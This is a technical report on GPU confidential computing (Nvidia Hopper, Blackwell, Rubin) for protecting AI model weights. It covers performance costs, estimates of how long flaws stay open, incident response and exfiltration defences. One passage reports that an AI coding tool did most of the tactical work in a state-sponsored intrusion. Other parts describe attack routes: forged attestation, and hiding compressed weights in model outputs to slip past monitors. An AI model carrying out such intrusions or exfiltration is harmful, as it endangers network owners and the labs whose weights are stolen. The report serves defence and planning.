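A lab that splits its model across eight GPUs has to verify all eight, since each receives part of the weights. Nvidia provided a separate verifier for Hopper's Protected PCIe mode. For Blackwell, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes an attestation service that checks the GPU and CPU reports together before the lab releases a key.

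NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers its system for running confidential containers, requires the operator to put every GPU on the server into confidential mode and assign them all to one virtual machine. The operator might not comply, so the lab's verifier should count the GPU reports and refuse the machine if one is missing or fails.

Blackwell does not protect against stolen CPU attestation keys, since an attacker who has one can still combine a forged CPU report with genuine reports from eight B200s.

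The only AMD processors Nvidia has approved for this system are Milan and Genoa, the third and fourth EPYC generations. Shen and Qin extracted Milan's root secret, and Nvidia has not approved Zen 5, which can hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor. A new GPU may therefore be paired with a CPU to which a lab shouldn't send its key.

### Planned improvements, not repairs

No public evidence suggests that Nvidia added NVLink encryption in response to an attack. The company had disclosed that Hopper lacked it. TDISP and IDE are general standards for PCIe devices, and Nvidia has not presented them as a repair for a Hopper flaw. Blackwell shows that Nvidia can close a known gap with a new generation, but not how quickly it could redesign a chip after someone reports a flaw.

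The table below covers the main gaps in Hopper's confidential mode.

| Gap on Hopper | Workaround in software | Blackwell | Usable on Blackwell from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted NVLink | One virtual machine gets all eight GPUs | Encryption circuits | After August 2025, and by 28 April 2026 at the latest |
| Bounce buffer between CPU and GPU | Software tuning hides much of the delay | Circuits for TDISP and IDE | Not yet on the platform tested in 2026 |
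| Unencrypted HBM | None | No confirmed change on the B200 | No date |
| Limits on how long one encryption key is safe | Changing keys during a session, but only with one GPU per virtual machine | Same need to change keys | Not supported in August 2025 |
| No direct link between GPUs in different servers | Sending data through the CPUs | No change in the 2026 tests | No date |

The April date in the first row is when Nvidia (2026) released driver 595.71.05, which Asad and Grunseid used to test encrypted NVLink. The 590 driver mentioned on the forum probably came earlier. On Hopper, single-GPU mode entered early access in July 2023 and general release in February 2024. It was generally available on the B200 by August 2025.

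Blackwell initially lacked Hopper's support for changing keys during a session. Nvidia did not support it on Blackwell in the August 2025 release, although Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that month that Nvidia's software replaces keys automatically. The release notes are more specific than their statement, so a lab should check the current edition before relying on key changes.

### How much speed Blackwell's protection costs

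Operators tend to leave protection off when it slows their workloads. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured the slowdown on one server with eight B200s and Intel TDX by running each workload with and without protection on the same GPUs and disks.

| Workload | Speed lost |
|---|---|
| Answering prompts on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Answering prompts on one GPU, standard software | 34–39% |
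| Long answers on four GPUs | 1.5% |
| Long answers on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Short answers on eight GPUs | About 14% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–12% in two tests, about 20% in a third |

Software had the largest effect on speed. The virtual machine encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In one test, vLLM, a widely used program, sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation. Encrypting them added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5, making it about 50% longer.

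Programmers can avoid most of this by recording a series of commands and sending them together. In a synthetic test, this reduced the extra time per step from 141% to 4%. Confidential mode also makes standard software wait while each new piece of text is copied back to the CPU. A software patch moves this copying to a separate worker so that the main program can continue.

Software cannot remove the slowdown from NVLink encryption. Encryption reduced the speed of transfers between GPUs by 10–18%, and small transfers took about four times as long. Operators can reduce the slowdown by splitting the model across fewer GPUs. In one test, four GPUs lost half as much speed to encryption as eight did and produced 94% as much text.

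Nvidia's own test gives similar results. On its B300, a later Blackwell GPU, Nvidia measured speed losses of 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of users. It advertises up to 98% of unprotected speed, but the average of those 14 results is about 96%. Nvidia used patched software, so its figures are for a well-tuned system.

For comparison, Chrapek and colleagues measured losses of 4.4% to 7.5% on a single H100, but with a different model and different software, so the figures don't show which generation is more efficient.

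A customer who turns on confidential mode with standard software could therefore lose a third of a GPU's output and turn the mode off. A lab can refuse to send its key to a machine with the mode off, but it would do better to supply tuned software with the model, so the customer has less reason to object. Neither test examined whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed it does, and did not measure start-up or attestation time.

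### Rubin: one protected area for a whole rack

Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends confidential computing from eight GPUs to 72. Its main system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack that also contains 36 Nvidia Vera CPUs. Nvidia describes the rack as a single security domain that protects the GPUs, the CPUs and the connections between them. VentureBeat reported that the rack encrypts every bus.

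These descriptions still don't settle whether Rubin encrypts HBM. Nvidia says the system "protects" GPU memory, which could mean access rules like Hopper's firewall.

Vera Rubin is on the market. Nvidia presented it at CES in January 2026 and promised it for the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Shilov (2026) reported in November that it brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. On 1 December, Nvidia's Ian Buck put shipments at more than 1,000 racks a month, according to 박 (2026) in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*.

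It is less clear when customers can use the rack-wide protection. Nvidia lists Rubin among the platforms that support confidential computing but omits it from its table for confidential containers. The omission is weak evidence of a delay, because the table also leaves out the B300, on which Nvidia has already tested confidential mode. Given the wait for NVLink encryption on the B200, a lab should still ask for a working attestation from a full rack before it plans around the feature.

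Nvidia now also offers "confidential bare metal", in which a lab controls a dedicated machine directly and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary.

On Hopper and on the B200 servers described above, a lab depends on Intel or AMD to repair flaws in the CPU and on Nvidia to repair flaws in the GPU. In a Vera Rubin rack, Nvidia makes both chips, so a repair that involves both needs less coordination between companies. But researchers have had little time to examine the Vera CPU, and the long record of Intel and AMD flaws is weak evidence of how Nvidia will handle flaws in its own CPU.

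## Estimating how long a GPU flaw would stay open

A flaw in Nvidia's GPU protection could stay open for about three months to nearly seven years, depending mostly on whether an update can remove it. No public record follows a flaw in confidential mode from the first report to the last repaired machine, so the estimate has to be a sum of separate stages. The lengths of some stages are based on dates from CPU flaws or Nvidia's chip launches. The rest are assumptions, such as how quickly a lab can move its model to new machines.

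### The stages of a repair

If an update can remove the flaw, remediation time is

T(patch) = develop + qualify + deploy + enforce.

Nvidia develops the fix and then qualifies it by testing it on the servers that will run it. The deployment stage ends when the lab's machines have the fix, and the enforcement stage ends when the lab's verifier rejects any machine without it.

If only new hardware can remove the flaw, remediation time is

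T(silicon) = design or revise + manufacture + ramp up + replace.

Ramping up ends when customers can get large numbers of the corrected chip with confidential mode working. Replacement ends when the lab's weights no longer run on the old chip.

Both sums start on the day someone reports the flaw to Nvidia and assume that each stage begins only after the previous one ends. If stages overlap, the total is shorter. If the CPU beside the GPU also has an open flaw, the lab has to wait for whichever repair takes longer.

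### How quickly Nvidia can change a chip

Nvidia plans a new GPU architecture every couple of years and an updated GPU every year, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Blackwell production began ramping up between late October 2024 and late January 2025, and Rubin's first quarter of sales ended in October 2026, so the gap between the two architectures was 18 to 24 months.

Nvidia appears to spend longer designing a chip than the short gap between its launches. The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* says that Nvidia first named Rubin publicly in June 2024, a little over two years before it went on sale. Design work must have started earlier. In March 2025, Nvidia added Feynman to its roadmap, and Jon Peddie Research gives 2028 as its target. These dates suggest a lead time of at least two to three years, with several generations in design at once.

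The best evidence on small revisions comes from Blackwell. In 2024 Nvidia changed one of the chip's masks, the templates for printing each layer, to increase the share of usable chips. The Next Platform (2024) quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, saying that the company had shipped samples in its second fiscal quarter and would begin ramping up production in its fourth, three to nine months later. Press reports at the time put the delay at three months or more, according to CRN's *Nvidia*.

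Those months are a guide to how fast the factory works, but not to how long a security redesign would take. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts that "there were no functional changes necessary", Quartz reported. A security fix changes how a chip behaves, so Nvidia would have to test it more thoroughly. Nobody outside the company knows when it found the Blackwell problem, so the repair may have taken longer than the public dates suggest.

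A corrected chip is also of little use to a lab until confidential mode works on it. Labs with large models had to wait for encrypted links between B200s, which began working somewhere between 7 and 18 months after Blackwell's ramp started. Cloud companies can add to this wait. When Chrapek and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper, only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered even the older H100's confidential mode in production.

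### A bug in GPU firmware

Suppose the firmware on the GPU System Processor mishandles one type of command in a way that lets a hostile host read protected memory. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command on this path, so such a mistake could occur in many places.

In the low estimate, Nvidia has a tested fix in three months, about as fast as AMD's first patch for Fabricked. The split into two months of development and one of testing is an assumption. This firmware comes with the driver, so the lab can put the fix in a new image within a week and change its key-release policy the same day. The total is about three and a quarter months.

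For the high estimate, the bug is in the VBIOS, and the operator has to install the update. Nvidia takes eight months to develop and test a fix, which is how long the slowest CPU patch with known dates took. Server makers then need three months, roughly the median for AMD's microcode. Operators need another three months to schedule restarts, and the lab needs one month to test and require a minimum version. The last two figures are assumptions. The total is 15 months, but the wait could be longer if the lab relied on Nvidia to revoke the old firmware.

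### A leaked root key or a faulty boot ROM

A single leaked key is the easy case, because Nvidia can revoke that GPU's certificate and the owner can replace the card. Intel released updated revocation lists 12 days after TEE.fail became public. Nvidia might respond about as quickly, but only if it knew the key had been stolen.

An error in the boot ROM that exposes the identity key of any H100 would be much worse. An attacker could buy a used card, extract its key and use it to sign false reports. New firmware might block the known attack within the 3 to 15 months estimated above, but it would not cancel keys that attackers already had. The lab would eventually need GPUs with a corrected ROM.

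The low estimate assumes that Nvidia revises the existing chip. It allows two months to correct and test the ROM and three months to manufacture the revision, which is the short end of the Blackwell interval. It adds one month for the ramp because 박 reports that Vera Rubin took that long to go from the first production rack to customers. Existing confidential-mode software should work with little change. If the lab then needs three months to move its model, the total is nine months. Nvidia might save a few months if it can correct the ROM through fuses in the factory, as it could on the Tegra X1.

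The high estimate assumes that Nvidia corrects the ROM only in its next architecture. If the current architecture has just launched, the next is 24 months away. Confidential mode for large models takes another 18 months, as it may have done on Blackwell, and the lab needs 12 months to move off its old machines. The total is four and a half years.

A new architecture is a good time for Nvidia to correct a boot ROM, because the company is revising the start-up sequence anyway. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that Blackwell can start the GPU System Processor through the SEC2 controller, whereas Hopper uses the Foundation Security Processor. But a new start-up sequence can also introduce mistakes.

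### A missing guarantee in GPU memory

If an attacker found a way to put old data back into the GPU's memory undetected, much as DDRop does with server memory, Nvidia might not accept this as a flaw. Nertney and Mandakolathur list replay attacks and "basic physical attacks" as threats that confidential mode should resist, but exclude "sophisticated physical attacks". Nvidia could class any attack that requires opening the GPU's package as sophisticated. The flaw might then stay open for as long as the chip is in use.

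An attack through software would be harder to dismiss, but Nvidia would probably still need a new memory controller to stop it. The low estimate assumes the lucky case where the next generation already has the missing protection and is 6 months from launch, as happened with some CPU flaws. Adding 7 months for confidential mode and 3 for the move gives 16 months.

The high estimate is based on AMD's SEV, where the chip that added memory integrity came 51 months after researchers published the problem. Adding 18 months for confidential mode and 12 for replacement brings the total to 81 months, or six and three-quarter years.

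Nvidia's roadmap supports a figure of this size. If a flaw were reported in December 2026, new circuits to fix it would almost certainly come too late for Rubin Ultra, due in 2027. They might also come too late for Feynman, due in 2028, because Feynman's design is well under way. If Nvidia keeps to its two-year pattern, the architecture after Feynman would arrive around 2030.

The table gives all six estimates in months.

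| Flaw | Develop, design or revise | Qualify or manufacture | Deploy or ramp up | Enforce or replace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware bug, low | 2 | 1 | ¼ | Under a day | 3¼ |
| Firmware bug, high | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 15 |
| Boot ROM error, low | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Boot ROM error, high | 15 | 9 | 18 | 12 | 54 |
| Missing memory guarantee, low | 0 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| Missing memory guarantee, high | 42 | 9 | 18 | 12 | 81 |

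In the two longest cases, 30 months pass after the corrected chip starts to ramp up, so a planner who counts only until a new GPU launches would underestimate the wait by up to two and a half years. It is better to identify which layer the flaw is in and use that row than to average the three cases, since no single flaw behaves like the average of a firmware bug and a design gap.

### How fast flawed GPUs leave service

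These estimates are for one lab that is trying to move. The world's stock of flawed GPUs shrinks more slowly. If operators retire a fraction *r* of the original units each year, and the whole fleet grows by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years the flawed units make up

share = (1 − *r* · *t*) / *g*^*t*

of the fleet. The formula starts on the day Nvidia stops selling the flawed chip.

Suppose one fifth of the original units retire each year, so the last ones retire after five years. After two years, 60% of them are still running. If the fleet has also doubled each year, it is four times its original size, so the flawed units are 60% ÷ 4 = 15% of it.

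| Years since the last flawed sale | Flawed units still running | Share if the fleet grows 75% a year | Share if the fleet doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 46% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 20% | 15% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% | 5% |
| 4 | 20% | 2% | 1% |

Doubling is plausible for now. NVIDIA reported that its data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 was 110% higher than a year earlier. It expects total revenue to grow by about 75% in its 2028 financial year, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). Revenue is only a rough proxy for the number of GPUs, because it also depends on prices and includes other equipment.

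The retirement rate is less certain, because operators may keep old GPUs longer if GPUs are scarce. If they retired a tenth of the flawed units each year, 80% would still be running after two years and would make up 20% of a fleet that doubled annually.

The number of flawed GPUs can also grow while their share of the fleet falls. Suppose the corrected chip arrives a year after the report, every GPU sold in the meantime has the flaw, and the fleet doubles in that year. The fleet then contains twice as many flawed GPUs as on the day of the report. Two years later, 60% of those are still in use. That is 20% more flawed GPUs than on the day of the report, though they make up only 15% of the fleet.

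### Why the location of the weights matters more

A lab's risk depends on how many of the machines that receive its key are flawed. The 15% of the world's GPUs that are still flawed cannot directly expose the lab's weights if it runs its model only on corrected ones. But if its contract is for older GPUs, every copy of its model may be at risk.

Even a small share is dangerous if the lab doesn't check. Suppose it sends its key to 20 machines picked at random from a fleet in which 15% are flawed. The chance that at least one of them is flawed is

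1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%.

One is enough, and the choice may not be random, since a dishonest operator can offer the lab a flawed machine on purpose.

If a root key leaks, the share matters even less. An attacker who has extracted the key can impersonate an old GPU even if the lab never rented one, so the danger lasts until the lab's verifier rejects that whole generation.

### Reasons GPU repairs could be faster

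Nvidia's GPUs have several advantages over the CPUs whose flaws account for most of the dates above. One is that Nvidia now releases new products every year instead of every two years, according to Mujtaba's *NVIDIA Accelerates GPU, CPU, & AI Platform Roadmap*. A circuit fix that isn't ready for one chip may therefore be able to go into the next one a year later, but only if Nvidia is willing to put new security circuits in its yearly updates. Nvidia has not said whether it would.

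Nvidia also controls more of the repair. It writes and signs the firmware and driver, publishes the reference values, and runs the revocation service. Some of its firmware reaches labs without passing through a server maker.

A few large customers also buy many of the GPUs. Cloud companies accounted for about 45% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in mid-2024, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia reports strong Q2, Hopper demand remains strong, Blackwell samples shipping*. By November 2026, Vera Rubin racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius, according to 钛媒体's *英伟达称Vera Rubin NVL72已开始出货，创公司史上最快产品爬坡纪录*. Nvidia could help a handful of these companies prepare before it disclosed a flaw, as Intel seems to have done with Amazon and Microsoft for Foreshadow.

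Replacement could be quick at a new site. Nvidia and Foxconn plan to sell containers holding seven preassembled Vera Rubin racks. According to 박, Nvidia estimates that the containers could cut construction from about six months to as little as 14 days once a site is ready.

### Reasons GPU repairs could be slower

Those advantages matter less when customers cannot get enough GPUs. In August 2024, Nvidia said demand for Blackwell was "well above supply". In November 2026, it was still paying to expand its supply chain, announcing agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the boards on which it mounts its chips. A corrected GPU adds no capacity if it replaces a flawed one, so an operator may prefer to keep both running. Nvidia would also earn more from new orders than from free replacements.

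Schedules can also slip for reasons unrelated to the chip. In July 2026, The News International reported a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Kyber, the rack for Rubin Ultra, had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028 (*Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). Nvidia denied the delay and said its chip roadmap was intact (Mujtaba, *NVIDIA Quashes Rubin & Kyber Rack Delay Rumors*, 2026). Even if Nvidia is right about the chip, customers can't use it without a rack.

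Closed designs probably delay the discovery of flaws because outsiders can't read the firmware, and operators install more of the affected GPUs in the meantime. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a fix is complete, and several CPU fixes were incomplete.

Researchers have only recently begun to study Nvidia's hardware as closely as they have studied Intel's and AMD's for years. GPUThor, the Rowhammer attack on workstation cards, dates only from August 2026. The next month, *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026) showed that a group had broken the firmware protection on a restricted version of the A100, a GPU that predates confidential mode. Neither attack breaks an H100's protection, but both suggest that few Hopper flaws are known partly because few people have looked for them.

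Firmware fixes that come with the GPU driver would probably arrive faster than CPU firmware fixes have, because the lab can skip the slowest part of a CPU update. Fixes that need new circuits would take about as long as they have for CPUs. Yearly launches can shorten the wait for the next available chip, but they don't shorten design work, and delays in supply and confidential-mode software could use up the time saved.

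### Could AI bring more flaws to light?

If AI finds flaws faster than vendors can fix them, a lab will have more unfixed flaws at once. There is little direct evidence from 2026 that AI has sped up the discovery of chip flaws, but the evidence for software is stronger. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to break into computer networks. According to VentureBeat, the AI searched for vulnerabilities itself and did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

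Much of a GPU's protection is software too, so AI is likely to matter first in firmware and drivers. Keeping firmware closed will also offer less protection if AI can quickly work out what a program does without its source code. Finding a fault in circuits or memory usually takes experiments on real hardware, which AI can help plan but can't replace.

Attackers already look for flaws in Nvidia's software. NHN Cloud, a South Korean company, said on 6 December 2026 that intruders had used flaws in Nvidia GPU drivers to get into its hypervisor. 钛媒体's *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞* dates the first attempt to 29 November and does not mention AI. An intruder with access to the hypervisor has the powers of the standard attacker.

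The average number of flaws a lab is exposed to at any moment is the number reported each year multiplied by the number of years each one stays open. If one serious firmware flaw is reported a year and stays open for 3¼ months, the low estimate, the average is 0.27, so a lab would be exposed a little over a quarter of the time. If each flaw stays open for 15 months, the average is 1.25. That average would rise to 2.5 if AI doubled the number of reports without speeding up repairs.

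AI could also help Nvidia write and test patches, which would shorten the first two stages of a firmware repair. It would do much less to shorten the months a factory needs to make a chip, or the delay when an operator is slow to install an update.

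## Protecting weights until the fix arrives

A lab can't recall copied weights the way it can replace a stolen key. Anthropic warned in May 2025 that whoever obtains a model's weights may be able to use the model without its deployment protections, such as filters that block help with weapons. The copy keeps working after the vendor repairs the flaw, so a flaw exposed for one day can do as much damage as one exposed for a year.

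A stolen model loses value as newer ones overtake it, and a lab can hide a watermark in the weights to trace a stolen copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found this cheap and effective, but a watermark only helps prove the theft afterwards. A lab should therefore act on the day it learns of a flaw, before it knows whether anyone has exploited it. If the alarm is false, the lab has lost only some capacity.

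### The response, in order

1. Identify the affected machines. The lab should start with its own key-release records, because Nvidia's reference design gives it no access to the operator's logs. The stored GPU and CPU reports show which versions each machine was running. The list should include machines that received the key in the past as well as those using it now.

2. Stop releasing keys to them. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describe a system with two separate checks. A key broker compares the attestation with its policy, and the key management system behind it then applies its own. Either can refuse, so the lab should change whichever it can change faster. This blocks new sessions but leaves the weights on machines that already have them.

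3. Move the most valuable models. The lab starts each model on unaffected machines, redirects its users, and shuts down the old session so that the hardware discards its keys and erases the GPU's memory. If there is no room elsewhere, the lab has to choose between switching the model off and leaving it exposed. A lab can also build its software to delete the weights unless the lab renews permission every few hours. That protects against a slow operator, but a hostile one could use the flaw to copy the weights first.

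4. Apply the patch. The lab can put a new driver in its own image, but Nvidia makes the operator responsible for rolling out host firmware. The machines should receive no model keys in the meantime.

5. Require the new version. The lab raises the minimum version in its verifier and readmits each machine when its attestation passes. An operator's assurance that it has installed the patch is not enough.

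6. Replace the keys. The lab encrypts the weights again with a new key and releases it only to repaired machines. This comes last because a flawed machine could leak the new key just as it could the old one. Passwords that open other systems are an exception. The lab should change those immediately and keep the new ones off the affected machines.

The records used in step 1 may be incomplete, because attestation shows what software a machine runs but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that secures most web connections. An attacker could let a client verify a genuine server and then divert the client's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation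 to the connection, and none prevented the attack. If a lab's key service relies on such a protocol, a key may have gone to a machine that isn't in the records.

If no update can remove the flaw, the lab has to replace the machines instead of carrying out steps 4 and 5. If the flaw exposed attestation keys, the lab also can't trust a passing result until the vendor revokes those keys.

### What each interim measure covers and misses

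Controlling physical access protects against interposers. TEE.fail requires both a compromised operating system and access to the hardware, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), so a guarded building removes one of the two things the attacker needs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable state attackers, calls for more protection than an ordinary data centre has, including two-person supervision in sensitive areas, entrances that stop one person from following another in, and AI chips that detect tampering and may erase their data in response.

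These measures don't stop an attack through software or an attestation forged with another machine's key. They also fail if the guards work for the attacker, as they might at a customer's own site.

Single-tenant machines keep other customers off the hardware. This removes the easiest way to exploit leaks through shared caches and stops another customer from running a Rowhammer program on the same GPU. It doesn't restrict the operator, who still controls the hypervisor.

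Limits on outbound data, by contrast, don't depend on knowing the flaw. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB can leave a data centre, an attacker can't send out more than 10 GB of anything. Anthropic already uses an early version of such limits. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce them, so that they hold even if nobody notices the theft.

An attacker may try to stay under the limit by hiding pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. To detect this, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a separate trusted server repeat the model's calculation, using the same random numbers the model used to choose its words, and flag answers the model was unlikely to produce. The paper estimates that this would lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model from about one day to more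 than 200 days.

Compression can undo much of that gain. A simplified form of Brown and colleagues' model of such a theft is

*T* = *M* / (*c* · *h*),

where *T* is the number of days needed, *M* is the model's size, *c* is how many times smaller the attacker can make it, and *h* is the amount hidden in each day's traffic. If the lab has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft each day, the attacker succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

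Brown and colleagues compressed a small model sixteenfold, then used extra training to restore nearly all of its accuracy on a standard test. If the same were possible for the 1 TB model, stealing it would take 12.5 days instead of 200. With a 5% daily chance of detection, the attacker's chance of success would rise from less than 1 in 20,000 to about 53%.

Outbound limits also have several gaps:

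- They don't stop someone who carries the weights out on a drive.
- They can't protect anything as small as the decryption key.
- They don't bind an operator who controls the network equipment. A lab can rely on them at its own site, but not at a customer's.
- Strict limits can hurt legitimate users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests letting the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which then writes the full text.

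These limits can also hinder an emergency move. Under Thiergart and colleagues' standard, weights too large for the outbound limit have to travel on encrypted physical media. A lab should therefore place an encrypted copy at its backup site in advance, using a different key from the main site's so that one leaked key doesn't open both copies.

If a model is split across machines, an attacker who breaks into one machine gets only part of the weights. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a full one. But if all the machines have the same flaw, an attacker can take every part at once. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of a model. Splitting therefore helps most when the parts are on different kinds of hardware or with different operators, but this would slow most large models considerably. Splitting also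 creates more traffic to protect.

Of these measures, only keeping a model off third-party sites removes the outside operator altogether. This is practical for weights because a lab can centralise them on secured servers, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). The lab's own staff and network remain risks, and the lab gives up customers who need the model in their own buildings.

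Switching to a different kind of chip may remove protection. Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, so a lab that switched to TPUs to escape an Nvidia flaw would have to trust the operator completely.

### Matching the measure to the layer

| Where the flaw is | First step | What helps until the fix | What doesn't help |
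|---|---|---|---|
| GPU driver, or firmware that comes with it | Stop keys and build a new image | A short shutdown | Waiting for the operator |
| VBIOS, BIOS or CPU firmware | Stop keys and get a date from the operator | Unaffected machines | A new image from the lab alone |
| Circuits that leak between programs | Require the vendor's microcode and settings | Single-tenant machines, against other customers | Single-tenant machines, against the operator |
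| Boot ROM | Find out whether the attack needs physical access | A guarded site if it does, other hardware if not | Version checks, if the flaw exposes keys |
| Root key | Refuse the affected generation | Another generation of chip | Guarding the building |
| Memory design open to physical attack | Stop keys to sites the lab can't guard | A guarded site and a list of accepted chips | Waiting for a patch |

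### Lost capacity or exposure: an example

Suppose a lab has 6,000 older GPUs and 4,000 newer ones, and a firmware flaw affects only the older generation. All figures here are invented. Each older GPU does one unit of work and each newer one does 2.5, so the lab has 6,000 + 10,000 = 16,000 units. Its flagship model needs 8,000 units and an older model needs 5,000, or 13,000 in total.

| Choice | Work lost | Models exposed |
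|---|---|---|
| Keep every GPU in service | None | Both |
| Switch off all the older GPUs | 3,000 units, or 23% of demand | Neither |
| Run the flagship only on newer GPUs | None | The older model |

The third choice is better than the first. The flagship fits on the newer GPUs with 2,000 units to spare, and the older model uses those 2,000 units plus 3,000 on the flawed machines. The lab then has to decide whether to protect the older model too.

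If each unit earns $1,500 a month, switching off those 3,000 units costs $4.5 million a month. Suppose the theft of the older model would cost the lab $100 million. Switching off is then worthwhile if the chance of theft is above

$4.5 million / $100 million = 4.5% a month.

If the flagship had needed those 3,000 units and its theft would cost $2 billion, the threshold would be just over 0.2% a month. Few labs could be confident that the risk of theft was below that once instructions for an attack were public.

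The calculation makes delay look safer than it is because it spreads the risk evenly over time. An operator who intends to steal the model will probably do so in the first few days, so a lab that debates for a month may lose revenue to a shutdown after the model has already been stolen. The calculation also counts only the lab's own losses. If a model could help someone build a weapon, the harm to other people may be much larger, and the lab shouldn't leave the model exposed just because the revenue justifies the risk to itself.

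With 1,200 more of the newer GPUs, the lab could have protected both models and lost no work. That is 30% more than it has, but the extra GPUs could run research jobs that the lab can interrupt in an emergency.

### What to settle before a flaw appears

A lab has little bargaining power once its model is already running on a flawed machine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise organisations that may need the highest levels of protection to plan now for items that take years, such as buildings and staff vetting. The group behind the SL5 standard wants labs to be able to switch to its full protections within six months. Even that is longer than the low estimate of three and a quarter months for a GPU firmware fix, so a lab can't count on building such protections after a disclosure. It should settle the following in advance:

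- Early notice from the vendor. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on allows purchase contracts to set requirements for notification and for the timing of updates. A vendor may refuse to share details of an attack during an embargo, but a lab can ask for less, such as a warning that names the affected products and tells it whether to move its models.

- Firmware deadlines for cloud providers. Beekman advises customers to confirm that their provider's patching programme meets their own policy. A contract could require installation within 14 days of the server maker's release. Server makers can take months themselves, so the lab also needs the right to leave without penalty if the whole process takes too long. The contract should say who pays for machines that the lab's verifier refuses, and the same terms should apply to the provider's subcontractors.

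- Spare capacity on different hardware. Two sites with the same GPU and CPU could fail together. The lab should rehearse the move with a real model, because a backup site that has never passed attestation may not work when the lab needs it.

- A rule for refusing old versions. The rule should state how many days the lab will tolerate an outdated version, with zero for a flaw that exposes weights or keys. Any exception should need two people's approval and should expire automatically.

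- A rule for missing information. The verifier should refuse a machine if it can't check whether Nvidia has revoked a certificate. In August 2025, Nvidia's *Releases* announced a change to the revocation service that was incompatible with the old way of connecting. A lab that hadn't updated its verifier could have lost access to the service, and a verifier that ignored the error would have kept accepting revoked firmware.

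- Records that nobody can quietly alter. Thiergart and colleagues call for continuous attestation checks and logs that reveal tampering. The lab should keep each machine's full report, because a future advisory may depend on a version number or status bit that nobody considers important today.
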